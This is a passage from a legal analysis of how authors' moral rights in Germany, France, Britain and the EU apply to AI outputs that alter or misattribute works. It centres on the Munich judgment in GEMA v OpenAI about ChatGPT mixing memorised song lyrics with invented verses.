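Mezzi and colleagues also suggest a route outside moral rights. The WIPO Copyright Treaty requires countries to act against people who knowingly remove electronic information identifying a work or its author. Developers who strip bylines from training texts may be doing this, but the author would have to prove that the developer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would enable or conceal an infringement. A developer who removed bylines only as part of routine cleaning can deny this.

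The opposing argument is that a right to be named presupposes someone who might see the work and wonder who wrote it, and nobody reads the copies used in training. Section 13 lets an author decide whether "the work is to bear a designation of authorship", which makes sense for a printed poem but very little sense for billions of numerical weights. The developer has neither claimed to be the author nor denied that the poet is, and even the German ruling of 2024 involved someone who disputed authorship. A list of several million names would also do little for any one person on it, because readers could not tell what each had contributed.

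Under present law the opposing argument is stronger. It is almost conclusive in Britain, because section 77 does not list training, and probably right in Germany. French law is less certain because its wording is so open, but the mural case involved videos in which viewers could see the artist's work, and the soft drink case tied the right firmly to a work. Bulgaria looks more promising for authors, but a victory there would not decide the matter elsewhere in the EU. Demetriades (2026), in *Verifying Human Works*, found clear differences even between France and Sweden, with the French right applying more widely and lasting longer.

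## The right against distortion, applied to model outputs

Germany, France and the United Kingdom all recognise the right of integrity, but authors have to prove different things in each country.

Section 14 of the German Copyright Act lets an author prohibit "the distortion or any other derogatory treatment" of a work if it could prejudice the author's "legitimate intellectual or personal interests" in it. This English wording is from Wolters Kluwer's *The destruction of the work does not infringe the moral rights*. "Derogatory" is slightly misleading, since the German word, *Beeinträchtigung*, means impairment and implies no insult. A court asks whether there is an impairment, whether it could harm the author's interests, and whether those interests outweigh the other side's. The author need not prove that harm has already happened.

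The French rule, Article L121-1, requires respect for the work and does not mention reputation. If someone rewrites a novel's ending and critics prefer the new version, the novelist can still object. French courts look for a change to the work or a betrayal of its spirit. The article contains no balancing test, though courts consider other people's freedom to create.

British authors have the hardest test to meet. Section 80 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires a "treatment" of the work, meaning an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation. The treatment must distort or mutilate the work or otherwise prejudice the author's honour or reputation. In *Confetti Records v Warner Music* (2003), the English High Court held that even a distortion must harm the author's honour or reputation. Rappers had performed over a dance track, and its composer complained that their words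 referred to violence and drugs. The claim failed because the judge found the words hard to understand and had no evidence about the composer's reputation.

| | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author must show | An impairment that could harm their interests in the work | A change to the work or a betrayal of its spirit | A treatment that harms their honour or reputation |
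| Harm to reputation | Relevant, not required | Not required | Required |
| Balancing of interests | Yes | Only through freedom of creation | No separate step |
| Unchanged work in a hateful setting | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Bad translation of a poem | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

### Balancing in the Mannheim museum case

The leading German ruling on balancing is *HHole (for Mannheim)*, decided by the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) in 2019. In 2006 Mannheim's municipal art museum commissioned an installation for one of its wings. Round openings in every floor lined up from the foundations to the roof, and a projector at the bottom sent a beam of light through them into the sky. The city later decided to rebuild the museum and removed the floors. The artist sued to stop the destruction and have the work restored.

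The BGH treated destruction, like distortion, as a kind of impairment under section 14, because it cuts the bond between author and work. Many German courts and scholars had thought that the section protected a work only against falsification, not against disappearance.

The artist still lost, because the museum's interests outweighed hers. The court said judges should assess the artist's interests by considering whether the work was the only copy, how creative it was, and whether it was free art or served a practical purpose. They should weigh these interests against the owner's structural reasons and wish to use the building differently. The owner will normally win if the art is inseparable from the building. It can also matter whether the owner gave the artist a chance to take the work back or copy it.

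A provider would have less to weigh against the poet's interests than an owner who needs to renovate a building. It would have to cite its users' interest in quick answers and the cost of preventing errors. It could also argue that a garbled answer leaves every printed copy of a poem intact. The poet could reply with the BGH's distinction between destroying a work, which makes it impossible to perceive, and altering it, which falsifies its form. Users liking the new version would not help the provider either. According to Nordemann (2021), in *Copyright case law of the German Bundesgerichtshof 2015*, an owner's "aesthetic interests" alone do not generally justify altering a work of art.

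The BGH also considered only whether the artist had to accept the building plan the owner had chosen, not whether a different plan would have spared the installation. Providers would welcome a similar rule, because they would not have to explain why they had not used a better filter. But the court developed this rule for owners altering their own buildings, and it is hard to see why it should apply to a provider whose model alters someone else's poem.

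### Adaptation in the *Les Misérables* case

The French writer François Cérésa wrote two novels that the publisher Plon presented as sequels to Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. In them, Inspector Javert, who appears to kill himself in the original, returns alive. Hugo died in 1885, so the economic rights had expired, but moral rights never expire under French law. His heir Pierre Hugo sued, and in 2004 the Paris court of appeal ruled in his favour. It reasoned that nobody could write a sequel to such a monumental and finished work without violating Hugo's moral right.

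The Cour de cassation (2007) overturned that judgment. It held that a sequel is a form of adaptation, and that heirs cannot forbid one after the economic rights expire, provided it respects the author's name and the integrity of the original. The appeal judges had not examined the two novels, so they had no basis for finding that the sequels altered Hugo's work or confused readers about who wrote what.

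A differently composed court of appeal then compared the books in detail. As Courtinat (2009) explains in *“Marius” and “Cosette” Declared Lawful Sequels to Victor Hugo’s “Les Misérables”*, the court decided that the sequels were not contrary to the "spirit" of Hugo's work. Hugo had never ruled out a sequel. The new story took place later, so its social setting was bound to differ, and Javert was not the central character.

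A chatbot doesn't violate the right against distortion just by writing a new chapter of *Les Misérables*. Hugo's heirs would have to show how the chapter alters the novel. They would have a better case if the chatbot presented the chapter as Hugo's own, because readers might be confused about who wrote it. A living novelist has more control, since her economic rights still let her refuse any sequel.

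### Lyrics, summaries and translations

In France, the songwriter in the earlier example could object to the two altered lines and the invented bridge without showing that they hurt her reputation. The Cour de cassation (2009) upheld a ruling against Universal Music that adapting a song for advertising violated its authors' moral right. That adaptation was deliberate and commercial, so the precedent only partly fits a chatbot's mistake.

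A German court would also consider how much the changes matter and how the chatbot presents them. GEMA relied on section 14 in the Munich lyrics case, which the next section covers. A British songwriter would need evidence of harm to her reputation, which would be much easier to show with an obscene bridge than with two clumsy lines. Section 80 would at least give her a right to rely on because, unlike the British right to be named, it does not exclude words meant to be sung.

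A summary can do an author more harm while copying less of the work. If a chatbot's summary describes an essay against the death penalty as supporting it, readers may think the author holds the opposite view. But a summary in entirely new words may contain no protected part of the essay, and section 14 of the German Copyright Act would then not apply. A German author would do better to rely on the general personality right, which already covers some misquotations.

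The result changes if the chatbot reproduces the essay's own sentences and leaves out a "not". That alters the protected text, and it is hard to think of a legitimate interest in the error. A French author could add that reversing the argument betrays the spirit of the essay, but the court would still have to find that the summary uses the essay and is not merely wrong about it. In Britain, cutting the original text counts as a deletion, and the harm to reputation would be fairly easy to explain.

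Machine translation replaces nearly every word, so a court can't identify distortion by counting changes. German and French law treat a translation as an adaptation, and the author can object if it distorts the work. Section 80 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 excludes translations of literary and dramatic works from its definition of "treatment", so a novelist can't use it against a bad translation, even one that damages her reputation.

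Where the right applies, courts should allow for losses that no translator could avoid. A rhyming poem will probably lose its rhymes in a literal translation, and an author who agreed to one should expect that. This allowance should not cover avoidable errors, such as translating "I never loved you" as "I loved you". Courts should also consider how the translation is presented, because someone who buys an e-book with the poet's name on the cover may blame the poet for its flaws, while someone who pastes a poem into a translation tool knows that a machine produced the result.

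### Altered images and hateful settings

The BGH has already considered something close to an AI image variation, in *auf fett getrimmt* (2016). A website had invited people to edit photographs of celebrities to make them look as fat as possible. A Berlin newspaper's website published 32 of the results, including an altered photograph of an actress, without naming the photographer. The pose, clothes, jewellery, lighting and blue background were still recognisable, and the appeal court found that the editing distorted the photographer's work.

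An illustrator could make the same argument if a user uploads her picture and an image generator keeps the composition but changes the faces.

The BGH refused the photographer's claim for 5,000 euros for harm to his non-financial interests. German law allows such payments only for serious violations that nothing else can adequately repair. The court accepted that viewers probably wouldn't blame the photographer, since his name did not appear and the article explained that contestants had edited the pictures. The missing credit gave him a complaint under the right of attribution, but it weakened his claim for money over the distortion. A poet could easily face the same problem if a chatbot altered a poem and left out the poet's name.

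The BGH's *Urheberrechtsverletzung durch eine politische Partei* (2017) confirmed that section 14 can also apply to the way someone uses a work, even if the work stays the same. In 2014 the far-right party NPD had played two songs by the band Die Höhner at its election rallies in Thuringia, straight after speeches by the party's regional leader. The band's interests prevailed because it had publicly opposed the party's aims and Germany's constitutional court had classified the party as hostile to the constitution.

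The party had paid GEMA, the German music rights society, for the performances, but this was no defence because the band had given GEMA only the rights needed for usual and foreseeable performances. A provider's similar licence may not cover propaganda either.

If a user asks a chatbot for a neo-Nazi leaflet and the chatbot includes a living poet's unaltered poem, the poet would have a strong claim under German law against anyone who distributes the leaflet. Her claim against the chatbot's provider would be less certain, because the user chose the setting. A user might also ask a model to write racist words for an existing tune. In a similar case reported in the German legal journal GRUR-Prax (2017), a Hamburg court held that combining music with a right-wing text unlawfully impaired the music. British law would help the poet much less, because printing her poem unchanged beside hateful text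 is probably not a "treatment" under section 80, although adding a hateful stanza would be.

### A new ending for *Raanjhanaa*

In August 2025 the Indian company Eros International re-released the 2013 Hindi film *Raanjhanaa* in a Tamil version with a new ending, made using AI, in which the hero survives instead of dying. The director, Aanand L. Rai, and the lead actor, Dhanush, objected. Eros defended the release by citing its ownership of the film.

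Section 57 of the Indian Copyright Act lets authors object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have assigned the copyright. Rai would have difficulty relying on it because Indian law treats the producer as a film's author. The screenwriter may have a better claim if the new ending distorts the script, which is a separate work.

Rai would have a much stronger case in France, where the director is a co-author and nobody may change the final version without the authors' agreement. German law protects filmmakers less than it protects poets, because section 93 of the Copyright Act lets filmmakers object only to gross distortions. But changing the ending so that the hero survives may well count as a gross distortion when the story concludes with his death. A publisher that used a model to give a novelist's old books happier endings could not rely on the special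 rule for films, or claim that the change was an accident.

### Errors without intent

Most chatbot errors are accidents, but the wording of the three laws gives a provider little support for arguing that an accident can't be a distortion. The test in each is what happened to the work or how it affects the author, and none requires an intention to distort. German authors can obtain an injunction without proving fault, but must show intent or negligence to get damages. In the photograph case, the courts refused the 5,000 euros partly because the newspaper had not deliberately targeted the photographer and had simply failed to consider his rights.

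A better argument for the provider is that distortion requires someone to start with a work and change it. A model that invents a verse by chance has not changed the real verse. But if the model reproduces the rest of the song from memory, it has added the invented verse to the songwriter's text. The argument is therefore strongest for an obscure song that the model has not memorised at all. Even then, the songwriter can complain of false attribution if the answer credits the verse to her.

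### An answer that only one person sees

Section 80 applies to poems and lyrics only if someone publishes them commercially, performs them in public or communicates them to the public. A British court would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot service communicates its answers to the public when each user sees a different one. Section 14 and Article L121-1 do not mention the public. A German court could still find that a mistake that only one person sees barely affects the author's interests, especially if the user quickly notices it.

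The number of users can change this assessment. At the rates measured for the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a thousand users entering the same prompt would receive about 215 altered copies. A provider could reply that the errors vary and no single false version becomes established. That argument may help if the changes are trivial, but if they are serious, the author has many false versions to correct.

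The BGH's 2024 ruling on disputing authorship in a statement made only to the author is only partly relevant here, because section 14 also requires balancing interests. An author complaining about a single private answer would probably have to show that the distortion was very serious or that others were likely to see the answer. If the user posts the answer, the harm is greater, but the user may share the responsibility.

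### When too little of the work remains

Changing more of a work strengthens an integrity claim only up to a point. If a chatbot rewrites two lines of a twenty-line poem, readers can easily recognise the original and identify the changes. But a chatbot that replaces all twenty lines and keeps only the subject has written a different poem rather than a distorted version of the original.

In *auf fett getrimmt*, the BGH set out a method for deciding when a new work is independent of the original. The court identifies the features that make the original creative, checks which of them reappear, and compares the overall impression of the two works. The new work is independent if the borrowed features have faded so far that the original served only as inspiration. Germany has since replaced the provision behind this method with the "sufficient distance" test.

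In *HHole*, the museum destroyed the only copy of the installation, whereas a chatbot that produces an unrecognisable poem leaves the original untouched. This difference weakens an argument authors might make from the case, that if section 14 covers total destruction, it must cover total rewriting.

Stories are more complicated than poems because their characters and plots can be reused without their sentences, as in the scene GPT-4.1 invented with George R. R. Martin's characters. The *Les Misérables* ruling suggests that a French court could treat such a scene as an adaptation. Martin would then have to show that it altered his work or misled readers about who wrote it. The right does not cover imitation of style alone. *AI, Authorship, Copyright, and Human Originality* (2026) calls this a gap in German law, because models can imitate an author's style or voice without meeting the traditional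 tests for a violation of integrity.

### Parody and pastiche

A parody changes a work on purpose, and EU law allows countries to exempt parody, caricature and pastiche from the economic rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined parody in *Deckmyn* (C-201/13) in 2014. A politician from the Belgian far-right party Vlaams Belang had handed out calendars whose cover imitated a comic book. The original showed a character scattering coins to a crowd. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent scattered the coins, and veiled women and people of colour collected them.

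The CJEU held that a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it and express humour or mockery. The parody can target something other than that work. But national courts must balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the copyright holder's interests. If the parody conveys a discriminatory message, the holder has a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with that message.

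This interest resembles the right of integrity, but a publisher can also rely on it. An illustrator or her publisher could therefore cite *Deckmyn* if someone used an image generator to turn her characters into racist caricatures and called the result a parody. The BGH reads this part of *Deckmyn* narrowly and warns against using the balancing as a general check for political correctness. In its view, this part applies only if the parody violates other people's rights and the author has a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with that violation.

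The CJEU defined pastiche in *Pelham II* (C-590/23), a dispute over two seconds of a Kraftwerk recording that the producers of another song had looped. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), a pastiche must "evoke one or more existing works, while being noticeably different from them". It must also engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with those works, such as a tribute, a stylistic imitation or criticism. The court excluded "concealed imitations" and plagiarism from the pastiche exception, according to *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat.

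The test is objective and is met if someone who knows the original can recognise the pastiche, so nobody has to decide whether a model can intend one. A story that openly plays with a novelist's best-known scene could qualify. If a user asks for a song's real lyrics and the model garbles them, the output almost certainly would not qualify, because someone who knows the song would see a mistake rather than a dialogue with it.

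A successful pastiche defence doesn't necessarily defeat a moral rights claim, since the EU exception concerns economic rights. In Britain, the parody exception leaves section 80 in place. In Germany, the BGH weighs the distortion when deciding whether a parody is lawful. The author's case is also stronger if the parody uses the work only to mock something else. A user who asks a chatbot to mock a politician by rewriting an unrelated love poem may therefore have a weaker defence than one who asks it to mock the poem itself.

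## GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich judgment on altered song lyrics

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, LG München I) decided a case about ChatGPT answers that mixed real song lyrics with invented text. GEMA had sued the two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, that had offered ChatGPT in Germany. GEMA won on the economic rights, but the court left the distortion claim undecided and dismissed the claim about the lyricists' names.

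*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official text of LG München I's judgment, concerns nine German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey and three by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics of all nine.

GEMA's lawyers used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and custom assistants based on GPT-4o. They asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, who had written them and how the first verse went. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers, and the lawyers had switched web search off in the custom assistants, so the lyrics had to come from the models themselves. The lawyers had also told the custom assistants that they were experts who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

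All nine answers contained changes to the lyrics. For Zuckowski's "Es schneit" ("It's snowing"), ChatGPT gave the chorus three times, word for word apart from the punctuation and the spelling of one word, but invented the verses. For "36 Grad", it gave the 25-word chorus correctly, then made up a first verse when the lawyers asked for one. The answer for "Männer" contained the song's first four lines, only fifteen words, along with invented text.

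### The arguments

GEMA asked for three injunctions. The first would stop OpenAI from keeping copies of the lyrics in its models. The second would stop it from reproducing the lyrics in answers or making them available to the public, whether complete, shortened or altered. The third would stop it from attributing the altered texts to the lyricists. GEMA also argued that the changes violated section 14, the German right of integrity, but the court treated this as a further ground for the second injunction, not a separate request.

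GEMA claimed that the models had memorised all nine lyrics completely and correctly, and blamed the changes on decoding, the step in which a system picks the next token from the model's probabilities. It argued that OpenAI had deliberately added randomness to this step and accepted that real lyrics would end up mixed with other text. Users can share their chats through public links, which search engines can index, so the altered lyrics could spread widely. GEMA added that people use ChatGPT as a source of knowledge and would therefore attribute the altered lyrics to the lyricists.

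The explanation that randomness caused the errors is not entirely convincing. If random choices had spoiled a perfectly memorised lyric, errors should appear throughout the song. In "Es schneit", the model got the chorus right three times but invented the verses. This suggests that it had memorised the chorus much better, and that always picking the most probable token would probably not have produced Zuckowski's verses either. GEMA also weakened its own point when it argued, to support its copying claim, that randomness hardly affected memorised text and mainly varied the remarks before and after it.

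OpenAI denied using a separate decoding algorithm after the model, and said that always choosing the most probable token could leave a model stuck repeating itself. The court did not decide what had caused the changes. The cause would matter mainly for damages, which require fault.

GEMA based its third request on the general personality right, arguing that crediting lyricists with words they never wrote is a false statement of fact. In the alternative, it relied on the second sentence of section 13, which lets authors decide whether a work carries a name. The lyricists wanted their names removed, whereas authors usually invoke section 13 because their names have been left out.

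OpenAI replied that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers by testing their prompts repeatedly and by setting up the lyrics experts. It argued that nearly all the answers were hallucinations rather than reproductions, that some of the matching fragments were too slight for copyright protection, and that the altered passages differed sufficiently from the originals. It also argued that if anyone had made a copy, it was the user, and denied that the changes could harm the lyricists' legitimate interests.

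The hallucination argument carried a risk for OpenAI. If ChatGPT had invented part of an answer, it had not copied that part, but it had credited it to people who had not written it.

OpenAI also objected that GEMA could not sue over such personal rights, but LG München I disagreed. In late 2024 the lyricists had personally signed agreements that authorised GEMA to bring claims in its own name over distortion and over violations of their general personality right by AI systems. The lyricists kept their rights, and the court saw no reason why GEMA should not enforce them. OpenAI had pointed out that the agreements did not mention section 13, but the court considered the section 13 claim as well.

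### Copies in the model and in the answers

The judges compared the answers with the lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised all nine. They ruled out coincidence because the questions were so simple and the lyrics so long and complex. OpenAI had tried to show that a user can steer ChatGPT into producing a lyric. Its example was a list of thirteen puzzles, such as multiplying six by six and naming the goalkeeper of Germany's 2014 World Cup team, whose answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court found that this only made GEMA's case more plausible, since GEMA's questions were nothing like those puzzles.

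LG München I held that memorising a lyric in a model legally counts as copying it, even if nobody can locate the lyric within the model. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores a song in compressed form and still counts as a copy. The court found that the text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies that developers make while preparing training data, and a lyric that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis. Lemley and Cooper note that courts and litigants had paid little attention to the copyright status of the model itself before November 2025.

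The ruling on the answers is more important for altered works. An answer infringes the economic rights if the creative elements of the original are still recognisable in it. Fifteen words from "Männer" were enough to infringe. The court pointed to the four parallel lines that begin with the same word, and to the contrast between outward strength and hidden fragility. The passage was far below the fifty-token threshold in the memorisation studies, so those studies can miss copying that a German court would prohibit.

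Adding invented text did not make the answers lawful. The chorus of "Es schneit" remained recognisable next to verses that Zuckowski had not written. OpenAI wanted the court to judge each answer separately and said the text for "36 Grad" had come from two prompts. The court treated the correct chorus and the invented verse as a single output because the lawyers had asked for one directly after the other.

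The court also found that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public. Anyone with internet access can use ChatGPT, and the law requires only that people can call up a work, whether or not anyone does. It therefore did not matter that different users might receive slightly different versions. For economic rights, this largely answers the objection that only one person sees each chatbot answer. ChatGPT's answers also created copies in the memory of the user's device and, through the chat history, on OpenAI's servers.

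### Why the provider was responsible

OpenAI argued that users make the copies, because their prompts start the process and determine its content. LG München I held OpenAI itself responsible, because it had trained the models on the lyrics and was answerable for the models' design and the memorisation. The lawyers' questions had supplied none of the wording, and OpenAI controls the copying even when a user triggers it by asking for a song's lyrics.

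The court distinguished ChatGPT from an online radio recorder, where German courts regard the user as the person who makes the copy. It also distinguished OpenAI from the operator of a sales platform, who is not responsible for the content of sellers' offers. These distinctions are reasonable, because a recorder copies a broadcast the user selected, while ChatGPT generates the lyrics from a model OpenAI trained.

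A provider may escape responsibility if the user provokes the output. The judges did not define exactly what counts as provoking it, but a user who enters half a novel chapter and asks for the rest contributes far more to the output than one who asks for a song by its title. A provider could well argue that the researchers provoked the results in many of the book experiments.

The court did not apply this reasoning to distortion, but it would fit. A user who asks for the lyrics of "Es schneit" wants Zuckowski's verses and has no influence on which false ones appear. But if the user asks for a ruder version of the song, they have chosen the distortion, and the provider could reasonably argue that the user is responsible.

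The court also found OpenAI at least negligent. A study published in 2021 had recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI had confirmed that the passages came from its training data, and one of its employees had co-written the study. The judges therefore did not accept that memorisation had surprised the company. The finding concerned copying, but it would make it harder for a provider to argue that an altered copy was unforeseeable.

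### Quotation and pastiche

OpenAI argued that the law on quotation and pastiche permitted the answers. A quotation must serve a purpose, such as explaining a statement, defending an opinion or engaging with the work. LG München I held that a language model cannot pursue such a purpose.

This goes further than the case required. A student who asks ChatGPT for an essay on Grönemeyer's lyrics with short quotations has a purpose for quoting them, even if the model has none. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT only for the lyrics, so there was nothing for a quotation to support. GEMA had also argued that the right to quote covers only unchanged text, which would have excluded the invented verses in any case.

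The court rejected the pastiche argument, saying that a model has no personality to express through artistic engagement with another work and that the lawyers' questions had no artistic content. The point about personality looks doubtful now that the CJEU has adopted an objective test in *Pelham II*, but garbled lyrics would almost certainly fail that test too.

### The undecided distortion claim

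LG München I dealt with section 14 in a single sentence, leaving open whether the answers also distorted the lyrics. GEMA had already won its injunction against the answers on the basis of the economic rights, so the question would not have changed the result. The judgment therefore gives authors no guidance on whether a chatbot's mistakes can violate the right of integrity.

"Es schneit" would have supported a fairly strong moral rights claim. A teacher who asked for the lyrics would have received Zuckowski's chorus along with verses he never wrote, with nothing to show where his text ended. OpenAI could have cited its users' interest in a general-purpose tool and argued that researchers have found no complete solution to hallucinations. That argument carries less weight when the provider can decline to print the lyrics.

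The distortion claim would have been weaker for "36 Grad" and "Junge" because ChatGPT did not name the lyricists. The missing credit had similarly reduced the harm to the photographer in the case of the altered celebrity photograph.

### The dismissed naming claim

The missing names also caused GEMA's first defeat on its third request. ChatGPT had credited "36 Grad" and "Junge" to the bands that perform them, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte. GEMA had asked the court to stop OpenAI from naming the lyricists as the authors of altered texts, but these two answers did not name them. A claim that OpenAI had failed to name the lyricists would have matched the facts better, but it would have been strange for GEMA to demand credit for texts it considered distorted.

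For the other seven songs, LG München I examined the general personality right. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allows a claim under this right when someone is falsely credited with another person's work and this could cause confusion about identity. LG München I read this as limited to works made by someone else. ChatGPT's answers were still recognisable adaptations of the lyricists' own songs, so in the court's view the dispute concerned the lyricists' relationship to their works, which section 14 covers.

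The judges saw no need to extend the general personality right to adaptations. Being named as the author of an altered lyric affects a lyricist's professional life, which German law protects less than private life. The law intervenes there against serious effects, such as stigmatisation or social exclusion, and the court found nothing comparable in these answers. That is probably right for a clumsy verse about snow, but an invented verse with racist content could lead to a different result.

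GEMA's alternative claim under section 13 failed. OpenAI may not use the altered lyrics at all, so the court saw no room for a separate order about the names attached to them. It explained that such an order is useful when authors have to tolerate an adaptation, for instance because they have granted a licence, or when they do not want to stop it. They can then demand only that their names be left off. The court therefore did not reject the idea that section 13 lets authors disown a distorted version.

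The related claims for information, damages and legal costs failed along with the request. The court valued the justified part of GEMA's warning letter at 480,000 euros instead of 600,000, and ordered GEMA to pay 20 per cent of the lawsuit's costs.

### What the lyricists gained

Economic rights provided nearly all the protection in this case, and they were effective. OpenAI may not show the altered lyrics under anyone's name, so a ban on naming the lyricists would have added little in practice. But the court did not find that the lyricists were wronged when ChatGPT put invented words under their names, and it awarded them no damages for it.

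The court's reasoning also brings authors' economic and personality claims into conflict. To win on the economic rights, GEMA had to show that the answers stayed close to the lyrics, so it could no longer treat them under the general personality right as works the lyricists had not written. A lyricist credited with an invented song may therefore have a better personality claim than one whose real chorus appears with invented verses, although the second false attribution is harder to notice. The court said that section 14 covers the second case, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had violated that section.

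This problem would become serious if OpenAI took a licence. In the lecture *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the German law professor Förster (2026) says that GEMA wants payment. A licence that allowed ChatGPT to reproduce and adapt lyrics would remove the ground on which GEMA won. The lyricists would then have to rely on section 14 to object to false verses, or on section 13 to have their names removed, and the terms of the licence would affect both claims.

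Another ruling from the same court raises doubts about the emphasis on professional life. In May 2026, LG München I (2026) held a search engine operator directly liable for AI-generated overviews that contained false statements about companies and violated their personality rights. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, not as search results. A company's reputation is at least as much a professional matter as a lyricist's, so the professional nature of the harm cannot fully answer GEMA's argument about false statements of fact. Still, a false accusation against a company can do much more damage than a bad verse, and the 2026 case did not involve adaptations of anyone's work.

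### Criticism and the appeal

Academic debate has concentrated on whether a model contains copies. Förster reports that the legal scholar Hofmann finds this part of the judgment essentially convincing, while Peukert objects that the model's parameters do not represent any particular work and so are not a copy in the technical sense. Peukert also argues that the output is not fixed before the system generates it, and that the court artificially split a single event, from prompt to output, into separate acts of copying.

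The objection that outputs are open results is correct for any system that picks tokens by chance, but chance has little influence on a strongly memorised passage. A chorus that ChatGPT repeats three times word for word is hard to describe as open. The objection is stronger for the invented verses, which might differ completely the next time someone asks.

Förster also asks whether the ruling amounts to a ban on language models, since nobody can license every text in the training data. LG München I accepted part of this consequence, holding that the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation. It considered the injunction proportionate because OpenAI could buy a licence, had known of the infringements for a year and, by its own account, needed only six months to train a new model. Courts elsewhere may take a different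 view. Förster cites *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the English High Court decided a week before the Munich judgment, as a partly different assessment.

None of the criticism that Förster summarises deals with the lyricists' names or with distortion, but the appeal could make both important again. If the appeal court decides that a model contains no copies, GEMA loses its first injunction. It might keep the second, because the Munich judges held that OpenAI could make the lyrics available to the public without a fixed copy in the model. If GEMA lost both injunctions, the appeal court could no longer avoid section 14 for the reason the Munich judges gave. This would not necessarily help the lyricists, because a court that held users responsible for the copying might also hold them responsible for the changes.

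The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court under the number 6 U 3662/25 e. The tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news report by the German music site laut.de, described it as still under way on 31 July 2026. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), published in October, notes that the judgment is not final and warns against applying its findings to every model. OpenAI had told the Munich judges to expect a wait of about eighteen months for an appeal hearing, which would put the hearing in roughly May 2027.

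Until then, GEMA can enforce each of the two injunctions if it provides security of 200,000 euros, and OpenAI faces fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. The court examined answers only from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025.

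## What EU copyright law and the AI Act require

The EU has harmonised most of copyright but has left moral rights to its member states. Recital 19 of *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the main EU copyright directive, puts moral rights "outside the scope of this Directive" and refers to national law, the Berne Convention and two WIPO treaties. *Directive 2006/116/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which sets how long copyright lasts, also does not affect national rules on moral rights, so French and German moral rights can last for different periods.

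Demetriades reports that moral rights were left out of EU copyright harmonisation mainly because they seemed to have little effect on the internal market, and disagrees with that reasoning because works now circulate online. Chatbots are further evidence for this objection, since a single provider may give the same garbled lyric to users in all 27 member states.

EU law still affects credit indirectly, mostly by making it a condition for using a work without permission.

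### Exceptions that require the author's name

Directive 2001/29 lets member states create exceptions that permit certain uses without the rightholder's consent. Several of these exceptions apply only if the user indicates "the source, including the author's name". They cover quotations for purposes such as criticism or review, illustrations for teaching or research, some uses by the press, and extracts from public lectures. For quotations, the user may omit the name only if giving it "turns out to be impossible". The exception for parody and pastiche does not require the user to name the author.

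Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain a living poet's work, and the answer quotes and discusses four lines. If a court accepts this as a quotation, the exception applies only if the answer names the poet. Otherwise, the quotation infringes the economic rights. The Munich judges would reject the exception even if the answer named her, because they held that a language model cannot pursue the purpose a quotation needs.

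The CJEU held in *Painer* (2011) that anyone quoting a work must name its author. The case concerned newspapers that had printed a photographer's portraits of Natascha Kampusch, an Austrian girl who had been kidnapped. The court added that naming the source alone would be enough if the photographer's name was already missing when the authorities lawfully released the picture for a police search. This would not help a provider that copied a poem from an unauthorised fan site that left out the poet's name. A provider whose chatbot can search the web would also struggle to show that it was impossible to find the author of a published poem.

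The naming duty applies only when someone needs the exception. A provider with a licence from the poet's publisher doesn't need it, so EU law would not require the poet's name, although the licence might. The duty also ends when the economic rights expire. If a quotation falls outside the exception because it omits the name, the right to sue belongs to whoever holds the economic rights, which may be a publisher that cares much less about the name than the poet does.

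The directive also contains the EU version of the WIPO rule against removing rights information. It covers anyone who knowingly and without authority removes electronic information identifying a work or its author, and anyone who makes a work available after the information has been removed. It could therefore apply to a developer who removes a songwriter's name when cleaning training text, and to a chatbot that shows the lyric without the name.

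Two conditions make this rule hard to use. The information must come from a rightholder, so a credit typed by a fan does not count. The author must also satisfy the WIPO treaty's test for the developer's knowledge of an infringement. If the mining exception permits the training, there is no infringement to conceal at that stage, so the author would have to connect the missing name to later infringing outputs.

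### Exceptions for text and data mining

Directive 2019/790 (European Parliament and Council, 2019) introduced two exceptions for text and data mining, neither of which requires anyone to name an author. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4 covers everyone else, including AI companies, unless the rightholder has opted out.

This makes sense for the analysis the directive describes, which produces information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A researcher who counts how often newspapers mention inflation publishes a number and reproduces no text that could carry a byline. It makes less sense for a model that can later reproduce the articles.

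The mining exceptions do not excuse a breach of moral rights. Article 4 is an exception only to listed economic rights, chiefly the right to make copies. If a developer lawfully copies a French poem for training and the chatbot later gives the poem a new ending, Article 4 may justify the training copy but is not a defence to the poet's objection to the ending.

A provider's best counterargument is that national law must not deprive an EU exception of its practical effect. If a French court required every training copy to carry its author's name, few companies could use Article 4 in France. This is a serious argument against compulsory credit during training, but it has little force against complaints about outputs, because a ban on generating false verses would still let developers analyse real ones.

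### The *Like Company v Google* case

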